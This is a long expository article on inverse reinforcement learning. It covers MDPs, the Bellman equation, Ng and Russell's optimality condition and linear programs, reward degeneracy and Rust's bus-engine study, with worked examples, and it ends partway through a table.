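# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward function from behaviour, and why it needs a model of the environment

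## The problem: behaviour is observed and the reward is not

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the behaviour of an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, and tries to infer the agent's reward function. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in each situation, and IRL assumes that the agent acts to maximise the total. An observer can see what the agent does but not these numbers. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a mapping from a reward function to behaviour, and IRL as the inverse of that mapping.

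The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for solving it. Researchers have since applied IRL to tasks as different as helicopter aerobatics and route recommendation. In all of these tasks, the observer needs some account of what each action does as well as a record of behaviour, because agents choose actions for their effects. Much of the later work concerns how to obtain that account or manage without it.

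### A room, a heater and a button

IRL papers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call by far the most popular model for the purpose. An MDP has five parts, which a small example can illustrate. A room has a heater and one button on the wall. Once an hour, the person in the room either presses the button or waits.

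The *states* are the situations that can arise, here a cold room and a warm room. The *actions* are pressing and waiting. The *transition model*, which many papers call the dynamics, gives the probability P(s'|s,a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. The button toggles the heater, but the switch is old and works only three times in four. Pressing in a cold room therefore makes it warm an hour later with probability 0.75, and pressing in a warm room makes it cold with the same probability. Waiting leaves the room as it is. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

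The *reward function* R assigns a number to each state. Some papers instead assign the number to a state and an action, or to a whole transition. Someone who likes warmth might have a reward of 1 for each hour in a warm room and 0 for each hour in a cold one. The last part is the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.8, a reward one hour away counts 80% as much as an immediate one, and a reward two hours away counts 64% as much.

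A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Press when the room is cold, wait when it is warm" is a policy. The policy's *value function* V gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each starting state. Under this policy a warm room stays warm, so its value is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5. A cold room has a lower value, 3.75, because the agent has to get the heater going first.

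The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ × Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

The sum runs over every state s' that could come next. For the heater the action values are as follows.

| Room now | Action | Chance that the room is warm next hour | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Press | 0.75 | 3.75 |
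| Cold | Wait | 0 | 3.00 |
| Warm | Press | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Warm | Wait | 1 | 5.00 |

Pressing beats waiting in the cold room and waiting beats pressing in the warm one, so no other policy does better. In general a policy is optimal when its values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s) + γ × Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

The value V of a state under the best policy equals the present reward plus the discounted value of whatever the best action leads to. V therefore appears on both sides of the equation, but Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that there is exactly one solution when the discount factor γ is below 1. Starting from any guess for V, repeatedly computing the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess converges to that solution.

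The table also shows how much the action values depend on the transition model. The reward in this example depends only on the room, so pressing and waiting earn the same in the present hour. Their action values differ by 0.75 in each state entirely because the two actions affect the next hour differently.

### The forward and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to find a policy given the reward and the dynamics. A planner that has the transition model can solve the Bellman equation directly. Reinforcement learning can do without an explicit model, because the agent can try an action in the environment, see which state follows and adjust its estimate of Q. Both approaches need somebody to supply the reward.

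In the inverse problem, the behaviour is given and the reward is unknown. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in the most basic form the observer has a known environment (an MDP without its reward function) and an optimal policy, and looks for the reward that makes the policy optimal. Observers rarely have a complete policy, since it would have to specify what to do in every state. Arora and Doshi therefore also allow the input to be a set of trajectories, sequences of states and the actions taken in them by the demonstrator (the observed agent, which many papers call the "expert"). The output is the reward function that best explains those trajectories.

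In 1998 Russell listed what the observer has to work with: measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's own body. When Ng and Russell restated the list in 2000, they added "if available" before the model. For some years the field dropped this qualification and assumed the model was given. Ramachandran and Amir, who brought Bayesian statistics to the problem in 2007, define IRL as learning the reward "given the dynamics of the system and the behaviour of an expert", and Arora and Doshi's diagram of the classical pipeline includes fully known transition probabilities as an input.

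Usage varies, however. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) uses "inverse optimal control" when the observer knows the dynamics and "inverse reinforcement learning" when the observer does not. A method's name is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it needs a model.

In the heated room, the inverse problem is small enough to solve by inspection. An observer who knows how the button works watches for a few days and sees the occupant press it when the room is cold and wait when it is warm. Those choices are optimal for any reward function that scores a warm room at least as high as a cold one. The observer can therefore infer that the occupant prefers warmth, if they have a preference, but not how strong that preference is.

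### Why infer a reward at all

One of the two uses Ng and Russell had in mind is scientific. Biologists and psychologists use reinforcement learning to model how animals and people learn, and such a model needs a reward function, which nobody can observe directly. Ng and Russell give the examples of foraging bees and singing birds, which a McGill University (2024) lecture repeats. A bee may weigh nectar against flight distance, time and the danger from wind and predators. A biologist cannot set those weights in advance and has to estimate them from what bees do.

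The other use is in engineering, where a designer wants a machine to perform a task but cannot write down the reward for it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving, where a driver balances many goals at once and it is hard to specify exactly how. Arora and Doshi consider a car merging into a congested motorway. A designer might give +1 for any action near the junction that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, and −1 for any action that moves it further away. This reward omits the need to keep a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind, so the designer adds terms and adjusts their weights by trial and error. Recordings of people merging already reflect the balance the designer is trying to specify.

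An engineer who has recordings of the behaviour could instead copy it directly, using *behavioural cloning*. This method treats each recorded pair of state and action as a labelled example and trains a policy, such as a classifier or a neural network, to predict the action from the state. Cloning needs no transition model, because it doesn't predict what an action leads to, and as Rawat and Rust point out, it also needs no assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally. IRL requires both, or some substitute for them, and usually takes far more computation. Cloning may well be the sensible choice when there is plenty of data and the task will stay as it was during the recordings. Its known weakness is that small errors can lead the imitator into states that the demonstrator never visited, for which it has no training data.

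The case for inferring a reward is that it describes a task briefly and transfers to new environments. Ng and Russell call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). They offered this as a presupposition of the field of reinforcement learning, and it is better read as a hope about inferred rewards than as a finding. The reasoning is sound enough, though. Arora and Doshi observe that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the preferences behind it stay the same.

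Suppose an electrician rewires the room. The heating now runs on an erratic timer that switches the room between cold and warm with probability 0.75 each hour, and pressing the button keeps the room as it is until the next hour. A clone of the old policy still presses when the room is cold, so once the room is cold it stays cold. A program that had inferred a reward for warmth could solve the Bellman equation again, using that reward and a model of the new wiring, and find the opposite policy, which is to wait when the room is cold and press when it is warm. The program would need a transition model of the old wiring to infer the reward and one of the new wiring to find the new policy.

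Economists make the same argument about government policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom varied the tax. A statistical summary of how Danes buy cars under the present tax is little help in predicting what they would do under a much lower one. Economists can make that prediction from estimates of what car owners want, provided the estimates are right.

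IRL can be a very slow way to find out what people want from a machine, because they have to pursue the goal themselves while the machine watches. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of someone who wants coffee at eight every morning. They could say so in one sentence, but to demonstrate it they would have to get up and make the coffee several days in a row. This objection is much weaker when the demonstrator cannot put the preference into words, as with the driver, or has no language, as with the bee.

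### Precursors in control theory and economics

The engineer Rudolf Kalman studied an inverse problem of this kind in his 1964 paper "When is a linear control system optimal?", before the name inverse reinforcement learning existed. Control engineers could already compute the lowest-cost controller for a machine with linear dynamics and a cost that grew with the square of its deviations and of the effort spent correcting them. That controller is linear, meaning that its correction is a fixed multiple of the deviation. Kalman started with a linear controller and known dynamics, and asked whether any cost of this form would make the controller optimal. He found a necessary and sufficient condition, as *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* recounts. Since a cost is a reward with the sign reversed, he was asking whether a reward could explain the controller's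 behaviour, though only for a narrow and convenient class of systems.

In the second precursor, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Replacing an engine too early wasted money, but waiting too long risked a breakdown. In the terms used above, the state is the mileage since the last replacement, the actions are keeping and replacing, and the transition model describes how mileage accumulates from month to month and drops to zero with a new engine. Part of the cost was not recorded in any ledger, because it included Zurcher's own sense of how much goodwill the company lost when a bus failed with passengers aboard.

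Zurcher supplied records on 162 buses over roughly ten years, and Rust estimated the model on 104 of them. The raw figures alone suggest how behaviour can reveal a cost. Replacing a newer bus's engine cost about $9,500, against about $7,500 for the buses of 1975. Yet on average Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles and more than fourteen months sooner. Rust reasoned that the newer buses' running costs presumably rose faster with use, because otherwise the decisions would make no sense.

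That inference assumes that Zurcher was good at his job. Rust defended the assumption by pointing out that Zurcher had over twenty years of experience and that his job gave him good reason to choose well. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a later replication, found discrepancies in how the original study had processed the data. Correcting them changed the estimates modestly but left the results of the main hypothesis tests essentially unchanged.

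In a footnote, Rust called this solving the "inverse" problem, thirteen years before Ng and Russell's algorithms. Unlike Kalman, who took the dynamics as given, Rust had to use the same records to infer both Zurcher's objective and how the engines aged.

### What a button press reveals

Rust could not have skipped that step, because the same behaviour can be optimal for opposite preferences, depending on what each action does. Suppose an observer who doesn't know how the button works sees the occupant of the heated room press it whenever the room is cold and leave it alone whenever the room is warm. If the button switches the heater, the occupant likes warmth. If the button is as the electrician left it and keeps the room as it is, the same behaviour is optimal for someone who likes the cold, since pressing keeps a cold room cold and waiting means a warm room may cool. The calculation is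 the earlier one with the two rooms exchanged, so a cold room is now worth 5 and a warm one 3.75.

Watching for longer will not help if the observer records only which action the occupant takes in each state. If the observer also recorded what happened after each press, they could estimate the transition model. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that IRL methods generally rely on either an explicit transition function or trajectories that contain the same information implicitly. The paper mentions partial exceptions that infer a reward from much more limited knowledge of the environment, but none that recovers an agent's whole mental state, including its beliefs, from its policy alone.

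The button may also not do what the occupant thinks it does. Suppose it is disconnected, so that pressing it has the same effect as waiting. An observer with a perfect model of the wiring would find every possible reward function consistent with the behaviour. But the occupant does not know the button is disconnected, and is pressing it because they are cold and want to get warm. To infer the occupant's preference from the press, the observer has to know what the occupant expects the button to do.

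## Which rewards make the observed policy optimal

Suppose the observer and the occupant of the heated room both know exactly what the button does. The observer could then test a proposed reward function by solving the forward problem and comparing the result with the occupant's behaviour. But there are infinitely many reward functions to test, so *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a set of inequalities that describes all the successful ones at once. A reward function satisfies these inequalities exactly when the observed policy is optimal for it.

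The inequalities apply to an MDP with finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the state. With n states, the reward function R and the value function V are each a list of n numbers. The transition model for an action a is an n-by-n table P_a, in which the row for a state gives the probability of each next state after taking a there. Multiplying P_a by V gives the expected value of the next state for each current state.

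It is convenient to call the observed action a1 in every state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, point out that this loses no generality, because the actions can be renamed separately in each state. In the heated room, a1 means pressing when the room is cold and waiting when it is warm, and a2 means the opposite. The two tables are then as follows.

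| Room now | a1: cold next | a1: warm next | a2: cold next | a2: warm next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

*Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same mathematics but keeps the original action names and writes P^π for the table of transition probabilities under the policy π.

### The derivation

An agent that follows the observed policy always takes a1, so its values satisfy the Bellman equation without the maximum:

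V = R + γ P_a1 V

Collecting the terms in V gives

(I − γP_a1) V = R

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The matrix in brackets has an inverse whenever γ is below 1, so

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) expands the inverse as the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + ..., whose terms describe where the agent is now, after one step, after two steps and so on, discounted by γ for each step. The entry in row s and column s' is therefore the expected discounted time that an agent starting in s will spend in s'. In the heated room, with γ = 0.8, the row for a cold start is (1.25, 3.75), which means 1.25 expected discounted hours of cold and 3.75 of warmth. The row for a warm start is (0, 5). With a reward of 1 for warmth and 0 for cold, these rows give the values 3.75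 and 5 found earlier.

Nothing so far depends on a1 being a good choice. For the policy to be optimal, no other action may have a higher action value in any state. Tel Aviv University's *Algorithms*, a set of lecture notes, explains why this is necessary: if some action did have a higher value in some state, the agent could take it on every visit to that state and do better overall. It is also sufficient. If no action beats a1 anywhere, V satisfies the full Bellman equation, whose only solution is the value of the best policy. So a1 is optimal when, for every state s and every other action a,

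R(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a1) V(s') ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

The reward R(s) appears on both sides and cancels, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Seoul National University, writes out. The discount factor cancels too, as long as it is above 0. (With γ = 0 the agent would not care about the future, and every action would be equally good.) Writing the result for all states together gives

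P_a1 V ≥ P_a V

where the inequality has to hold in every position of the list. Substituting the formula for V and moving everything to the left gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every action a other than a1

For the heated room, both rows of P_a1 − P_a2 are (−0.75, 0.75). Multiplying by the inverse turns each of them into (−0.9375, 0.9375), so the condition is

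0.9375 × (R_warm − R_cold) ≥ 0

The observer reached the same conclusion earlier by inspection. With a reward of 1 for warmth, the left-hand side is 0.9375. Multiplying it by the discount factor of 0.8 gives 0.75, which is the difference between the action values of pressing and waiting.

Checking single actions instead of whole policies requires far fewer comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the Indian Institute of Science, states the requirement in its most direct form, that the demonstrator's policy must be worth at least as much as every other policy. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhu and colleagues test on a 16-by-16 grid with five possible moves, where the number of deterministic policies has 179 digits. For the same grid, the condition on single actions needs only 1,024 inequalities, four for each of the 256 squares.

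### The two places where the transition model enters

The transition model appears twice in the condition. The factor (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ converts rewards into the long-run value of being in each state, assuming the demonstrator continues to act as observed. It depends only on the dynamics of the observed actions. The factor P_a1 − P_a is the change in the probability of reaching each state next when the demonstrator takes a1 instead of a, so it also depends on the dynamics of actions the demonstrator did not take.

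An example has two states, A and B, and two actions, a1 and a2. From either state, a1 leads to B with probability p and a2 leads to B with probability q. Otherwise the next state is A. The demonstrator always takes a1.

Because the chances of the next state are the same from A as from B, so is the expected value of the next state, which can be called M. Then V_A = R_A + γM and V_B = R_B + γM, and subtracting one from the other gives V_B − V_A = R_B − R_A. Taking a1 instead of a2 raises the chance of reaching B by p − q and lowers the chance of reaching A by the same amount. The expected value of the next state therefore changes by (p − q)(V_B − V_A), and the condition reduces to

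(p − q)(R_B − R_A) ≥ 0

If p is greater than q, the demonstrator likes B at least as much as A. If q is greater than p, the demonstrator likes A at least as much as B. If they are equal, the left-hand side is zero for every reward, and the observer learns nothing from the behaviour. Suppose the observer knows that p is 0.7. The demonstrator's constant choice of a1 is then evidence that the demonstrator prefers B if q is 0.6, but A if q is 0.8, so a modest error in q, which describes an action the demonstrator never takes, can reverse the conclusion.

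The result for equal p and q relies on the reward depending only on the state. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, Vaidyanath describes this restriction as a simplification that is easy to lift. Lifting it takes only easy algebra, but it weakens the conclusions. If the reward can also depend on the action, R no longer cancels from the comparison, and the observer can explain any policy in any environment by supposing that the demonstrator enjoys the actions themselves, such as pressing the button.

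With only two states, valuing the future affects the size of the left-hand side but never its sign. It takes a third state to see how it can change the conclusion. Suppose someone can be at home, on a bus or at the beach. Each hour they can go on or go home. Going on leads from home to the bus and from the bus to the beach, and at the beach it means staying there. Going home leads home from anywhere. An observer sees them go on in every state. With γ = 0.8, the condition at home is

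0.2 R_bus + 0.8 R_beach ≥ R_home

The person chose the bus over staying at home but may still dislike buses, because most of the weight falls on the reward at the beach. An observer who believed that the bus drove in circles and never reached the beach would compute a different inverse matrix and obtain R_bus ≥ R_home, meaning that the person likes being on the bus at least as much as being at home. The two observers agree about where the person will be an hour after leaving home and disagree only about what happens after that.

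### Degeneracy

Any reward that gives every state the same number c, including R = 0, satisfies the condition for every policy in every environment. Every state then has the value c/(1 − γ), and since each row of P_a1 and P_a sums to 1, the two actions lead to the same expected value and the left-hand side is zero. The agent's total reward is the same whatever it does, so every policy is optimal.

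Adding a constant to a reward that makes the observed policy optimal therefore gives another reward that also makes it optimal. The occupant of the heated room might enjoy both temperatures or find both miserable, and would use the button the same way in either case.

The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a *convex cone*, which means that multiplying a solution by a positive number, or adding two solutions together, gives another solution. This follows because each inequality is linear in R and has zero on the right, so it admits the rewards on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) characterises the solutions by linear inequalities when states and actions are continuous, and they form a convex cone there too.

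Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give another description of the cone. They represent a policy by the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action, scaled so that the frequencies add up to 1. The policy's total reward is proportional to the sum of each frequency multiplied by the corresponding reward. The frequencies that the environment allows form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and an optimal policy is a point of the solid that lies furthest in the direction given by the reward. The rewards that make the demonstrator's policy optimal are therefore the directions in which its point lies furthest, and they form the normal cone at that point. A deterministic policy sits at a corner, and many directions can have the same corner as their furthest point, just as a box can be tilted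 in many ways with the same corner at the top.

In the journey to the beach, many different rewards make the observed policy optimal. At the bus and at the beach, the condition is 1.8 R_beach ≥ 0.8 R_bus + R_home. Setting the reward for home to 0 and for the beach to 1 uses up the freedom to add a constant and to rescale. The two inequalities then allow any reward for the bus between −4 and 2.25. The policy is optimal whether the person hates the bus four times as much as they like the beach or likes the bus 2.25 times as much as the beach.

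Ng and Russell use *degeneracy* to mean that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of different rewards. Later papers often apply the word "degenerate" more narrowly, to individual rewards such as R = 0. According to *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024), the practical problem is that anyone who wants to use an inferred reward has to select one from the set, and a degenerate reward does not distinguish the demonstrator's policy from others.

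According to Vaidyanath, Ng and Russell point out that requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes the useless reward R = 0 but leaves rewards arbitrarily close to it. For example, a reward of one millionth for a warm room and 0 for a cold one makes the occupant's policy uniquely optimal. The small numbers are harmless in themselves, because multiplying every reward by a million doesn't change how policies rank. The more serious problem is that the requirement hardly narrows the choice between rewards of different shapes. For the bus, it would exclude only the end points, −4 and 2.25. Ng and Russell instead used linear programs to choose one reward from the set.

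At the other extreme, the cone may contain only constant rewards. Suppose the occupant of the heated room presses the button every hour, whatever the temperature. In a cold room, pressing makes warmth more likely than waiting does, so the condition requires R_warm ≥ R_cold. In a warm room, pressing makes warmth less likely, so it requires R_cold ≥ R_warm. Only equal rewards satisfy both. Komanduru and Honorio describe this case geometrically and conclude that no nonzero reward makes the policy optimal. Constant rewards always do, so the conclusion should be that no *non-constant* reward does. The case still shows that a reward on states cannot meaningfully explain every behaviour.

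### What the observer has to know

The derivation assumes that the observer knows the full policy, but observers rarely do. An observer who has only seen the person sitting on the beach cannot fill in the other rows of P_a1, because those rows depend on what the person does at home and on the bus.

The demonstrator also has to be optimal in every state. Someone who likes warmth but presses the button every hour out of habit violates the condition for every reward that favours warmth, even though half of their behaviour fits such a reward perfectly. Zhu and colleagues met this problem with animals in behavioural experiments, because the animals may pursue a series of conflicting subgoals. A single reward inferred for the whole sequence is then likely to be R = 0. The researchers therefore divide the recording into stretches and infer a separate reward for each.

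Kim and colleagues relax the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. They accept a reward if the demonstrator's total under it is within a stated amount of the best possible total. With several demonstrators, they keep only the rewards that pass this test for all of them, which still include constant rewards. The observer needs to know how far from optimal each demonstrator might be, which may be hard to judge before knowing what the demonstrator wants.

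The inference also assumes that the observer sees the same state as the demonstrator. If the occupant checks the weather forecast before deciding whether to heat the room, an observer who records only the room's temperature will see them press in some cold hours and wait in others. An optimal agent takes different actions in the same state only if they are equally good, so the observer would wrongly conclude that the occupant has no preference between warmth and cold.

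The observer must also know the discount factor, although its effect depends on the environment. It cancels in the example with p and q. In the journey to the beach, the weights on the bus and the beach are 1 − γ and γ, so an observer who thought the person was very impatient would put most of the weight on the bus ride.

Finally, the observer has to know P_a for every action, including those the demonstrator never takes. If each state has a single best action and the demonstrator always takes it, their behaviour leaves no record of what the alternatives would do. A long enough recording of what happened after each choice lets the observer estimate p as precisely as they like, but it contains no information about q. The observer has to learn q another way, such as by trying a2 themselves or studying how the environment works. Rust had better data, because Zurcher's records showed what followed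 from both of his actions.

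## Ng and Russell's three algorithms

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell use a heuristic to choose one reward from the cone that satisfies the optimality condition. They favour rewards under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as wide a margin as possible, and they apply this heuristic in three settings.

| Setting | Record of the behaviour | Form of the reward | Access to the dynamics |
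|---|---|---|---|
| Small state space | The full policy | One number per state | The transition table for every action |
| Large or infinite state space | The full policy | A weighted sum of features | Expected values of the next state, for every action, at sampled states |
| Trajectories only | Recorded trajectories | A weighted sum of features | A simulator that can run any policy, and a planner |

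### Small state spaces

A linear program is an optimisation problem in which the quantity to maximise and the constraints are all linear in the unknowns. Standard software solves even large ones quickly. Here the unknowns are the n rewards, and the observer supplies the policy, the discount factor and the table P_a for every action. In the form that Komanduru and Honorio give, the program is to maximise

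Σ_s min over a ≠ a1 of [ (P_a1(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every a ≠ a1, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every s

where P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s. The expression in square brackets comes from the optimality condition and measures how far a1 is ahead of a in state s. The minimum picks out the next-best action, so the first sum adds up the demonstrator's lead over the best alternative in every state. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, adds up the lead over every alternative instead. In that version a huge lead over a terrible action can make up for a narrow lead over a tempting one.

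Because the solutions form a cone, the margins could grow without limit if there were no bound R_max.

Minimums and absolute values are not linear, but extra variables can replace both. For each state, the observer adds a variable m(s), constrained to be no larger than the lead over any alternative. Maximising the sum of these variables raises each one to the smallest lead in its state. A second variable for each state, at least as large as both R(s) and −R(s), replaces the absolute value.

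The journey to the beach shows what the program selects. The person goes on in every state, and going home is the only alternative. Adding up the three margins gives

4.4 R_beach − 3 R_home − 1.4 R_bus

With R_max = 1, the solution depends on the penalty coefficient λ as follows.

| λ | Home | Bus | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.4 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 3 and 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
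| Above 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The term with λ is an *L1 penalty*, which subtracts λ for each unit of reward, positive or negative, however small the reward is. In this example, a state gets a non-zero reward only if a unit of reward there adds more than λ to the total margin. A unit of negative reward on the bus adds 1.4, so the bus's reward is the first to become zero as λ rises, followed by home's and then the beach's. A penalty on the squares of the rewards would shrink the bus's reward without ever making it zero, because the penalty per unit is close to zero when the reward is very small. The bus's reward would then be −0.7/λ for any large λ.

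The last row of the table illustrates what Vaidyanath describes as a phase transition: the solution is R = 0 when λ is above a threshold λ₀, and stays well away from zero when λ is below it. This happens because doubling R doubles both the margins and the penalty. If any allowed reward has a margin greater than its penalty, the best solution scales it up until some state reaches R_max. Otherwise, the best solution is zero. Vaidyanath recommends a λ just below λ₀, which gives the simplest reward that still explains anything. In the example, λ₀ is 4.4, and a λ just below that gives a reward only at the beach.

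Ng and Russell justify the penalty by arguing that small rewards are simpler and that, other things being equal, a simpler explanation is preferable. But the penalty also treats zero as special, although only the differences between rewards matter. The first and third rows of the table describe the same preferences, those of a person who likes the beach and is indifferent between home and the bus. In the second row, the reward for the bus is halfway between those for home and the beach. The observer's conclusion about the bus therefore changes twice as λ rises from 1 to 2 to 4, even though the evidence is the same.

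The behaviour provides no better support for the margin term. People may well have preferences under which a mistake loses very little reward, and a program that maximises that loss will tend to miss those preferences. Komanduru and Honorio describe both terms as choices that single out one solution. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell noted that other heuristics might be useful.

Komanduru and Honorio also tested how well the program works with estimated transition tables. They generated thirty random problems with five states and five actions, and another thirty with seven of each. In every problem, some reward made a1 strictly best in all states. They estimated the tables from trajectories with random actions, so the data covered the alternatives as well as a1, and then checked whether the inferred reward made a1 optimal under the true tables. Their own program, which minimises the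 L1 penalty while requiring a margin of at least 1 in every inequality, succeeded in almost every trial once it had enough samples, while Ng and Russell's succeeded far less often.

This is probably because Ng and Russell maximise the sum of the margins, so a solution can have large margins in some states and none in others. Where the margin is zero, the slightest error in the table can make another action better. The comparison is a little unfair because the program was designed for exact tables, but it matters to anyone who has to estimate them.

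### Large and infinite state spaces

When the state is a position and a velocity, nobody can list a reward for every state. Ng and Russell therefore write the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, functions of the state that the observer chooses in advance:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + ... + α_dφ_d(s)

For a car, φ₁ might be speed and φ₂ the distance to the car in front. The observer now has to find only the d weights.

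The problem stays linear because expected values are linear. Let V_i be the value function that the observed policy would have if φ_i were the whole reward. The policy's actual value is then V = α₁V₁ + ... + α_dV_d. The observer computes each V_i once, before knowing any of the weights, and the optimality condition becomes a linear inequality in the weights for each state s and each alternative a:

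E[V(s') after a1] ≥ E[V(s') after a]

There are still infinitely many states and so infinitely many inequalities. Ng and Russell check the condition only at a large sample of states. They also no longer insist that it hold there, because the chosen features may be unable to express any reward, apart from trivial ones, that makes the observed policy optimal. If x is the demonstrator's lead over the next-best action in a sampled state, they maximise the sum over sampled states of

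p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and 2x if x < 0

so that falling short by some amount costs twice what a lead of the same size earns. Because p(x) is the smaller of x and 2x, the problem is again a linear program. It also needs a bound on the weights, for the same reason as before.

*Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a survey of methods for inferring objectives from decisions of all kinds, distinguishes classical methods from data-driven ones. Classical methods accept only objectives that make the observed decisions exactly optimal, while data-driven methods penalise the misfit instead, which suits noisy data and models that are partly wrong.

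The drawback is that the inferred reward may fail to explain the behaviour. Suppose that the observer of the journey to the beach has only one feature, which is 1 on the bus and 0 elsewhere, and that its weight must lie between −1 and 1. With a weight of α, the margin is 0.2α at home and −0.8α in each of the other two states. A weight of −1 violates the condition at home, which subtracts 0.4 from the score, but it adds 0.8 on the bus and 0.8 at the beach, for a total of 1.2. A weight of 1 scores −3 and a weight of 0 scores 0. The program therefore chooses −1, which penalises being on the bus and so doesn't explain why the person got on. The features are at fault, since adding one for the beach would have allowed a reward that explains the trip.

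The observer no longer needs a complete transition table, but still has to know the likely next states for every action from each sampled state. Computing V_i also requires knowing what would happen if the agent followed the observed policy from each of those next states.

Checking the condition at only a sample of states also doesn't guarantee that it holds at the others. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* gives a probabilistic guarantee for randomly sampled constraints. With enough samples, the solution is likely to satisfy the condition everywhere except on a set of states and actions that the sampling would rarely pick. But the number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space, and some regions may be more informative than others, so it matters where the samples fall.

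In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) instead cover the state space with evenly spread points. They require a margin of at least 1 at every point, and they show that it stays positive between points because there is a limit on how quickly it can change. Their method estimates the dynamics from samples but assumes the observer can try any action from any state.

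### Trajectories only

In the most realistic setting, the observer has only recordings of the demonstrator, without the full policy or a transition table. Ng and Russell assume that every run begins in the same state s₀. This loses little generality, because s₀ can be an artificial state that leads to the real starting points.

For each feature, the observer adds up its discounted total along each recorded trajectory,

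φ_i(s₀) + γφ_i(s₁) + γ²φ_i(s₂) + ...

and averages over the trajectories. Later papers call the expected totals the policy's *feature expectations*. Multiplying each average by its weight α_i and adding the results gives an estimate of the policy's value from s₀ that is linear in the weights. The estimate for the demonstrator needs no model at all, because the recordings already reflect the dynamics.

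But a value means little on its own, since the observer has to know what the demonstrator could have had instead. The algorithm therefore builds up a set of candidate policies to compare with the demonstrator:

1. Start with one candidate policy, chosen at random.
2. Run every candidate in a simulator and estimate its feature expectations.
3. Solve a linear program for the weights that maximise the sum, over the candidates, of p(the demonstrator's value minus the candidate's value), with the same function p and a bound on the weights.
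4. Find the best policy for the resulting reward, using a planner or reinforcement learning.
5. Add that policy to the set of candidates and return to step 2.

The planner finds the policy that earns the most under the current reward. If that policy earns more than the demonstrator's, the current weights must be wrong, and the next linear program has to take the new policy into account. According to Vaidyanath, the loop runs until the user is "satisfied". By then it has produced a policy as well as a reward, as Martin points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya.

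Suppose someone in the town with the beach repeatedly takes the bus and comes straight home, never staying on to the beach. Each place has one feature, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.8, the discounted hours in each place are as follows.

| Policy, starting at home | Home | Bus | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator: out on the bus and straight back | 2.78 | 2.22 | 0 |
| Candidate 1: always go on | 1.00 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
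| Candidate 2: stay at home | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |

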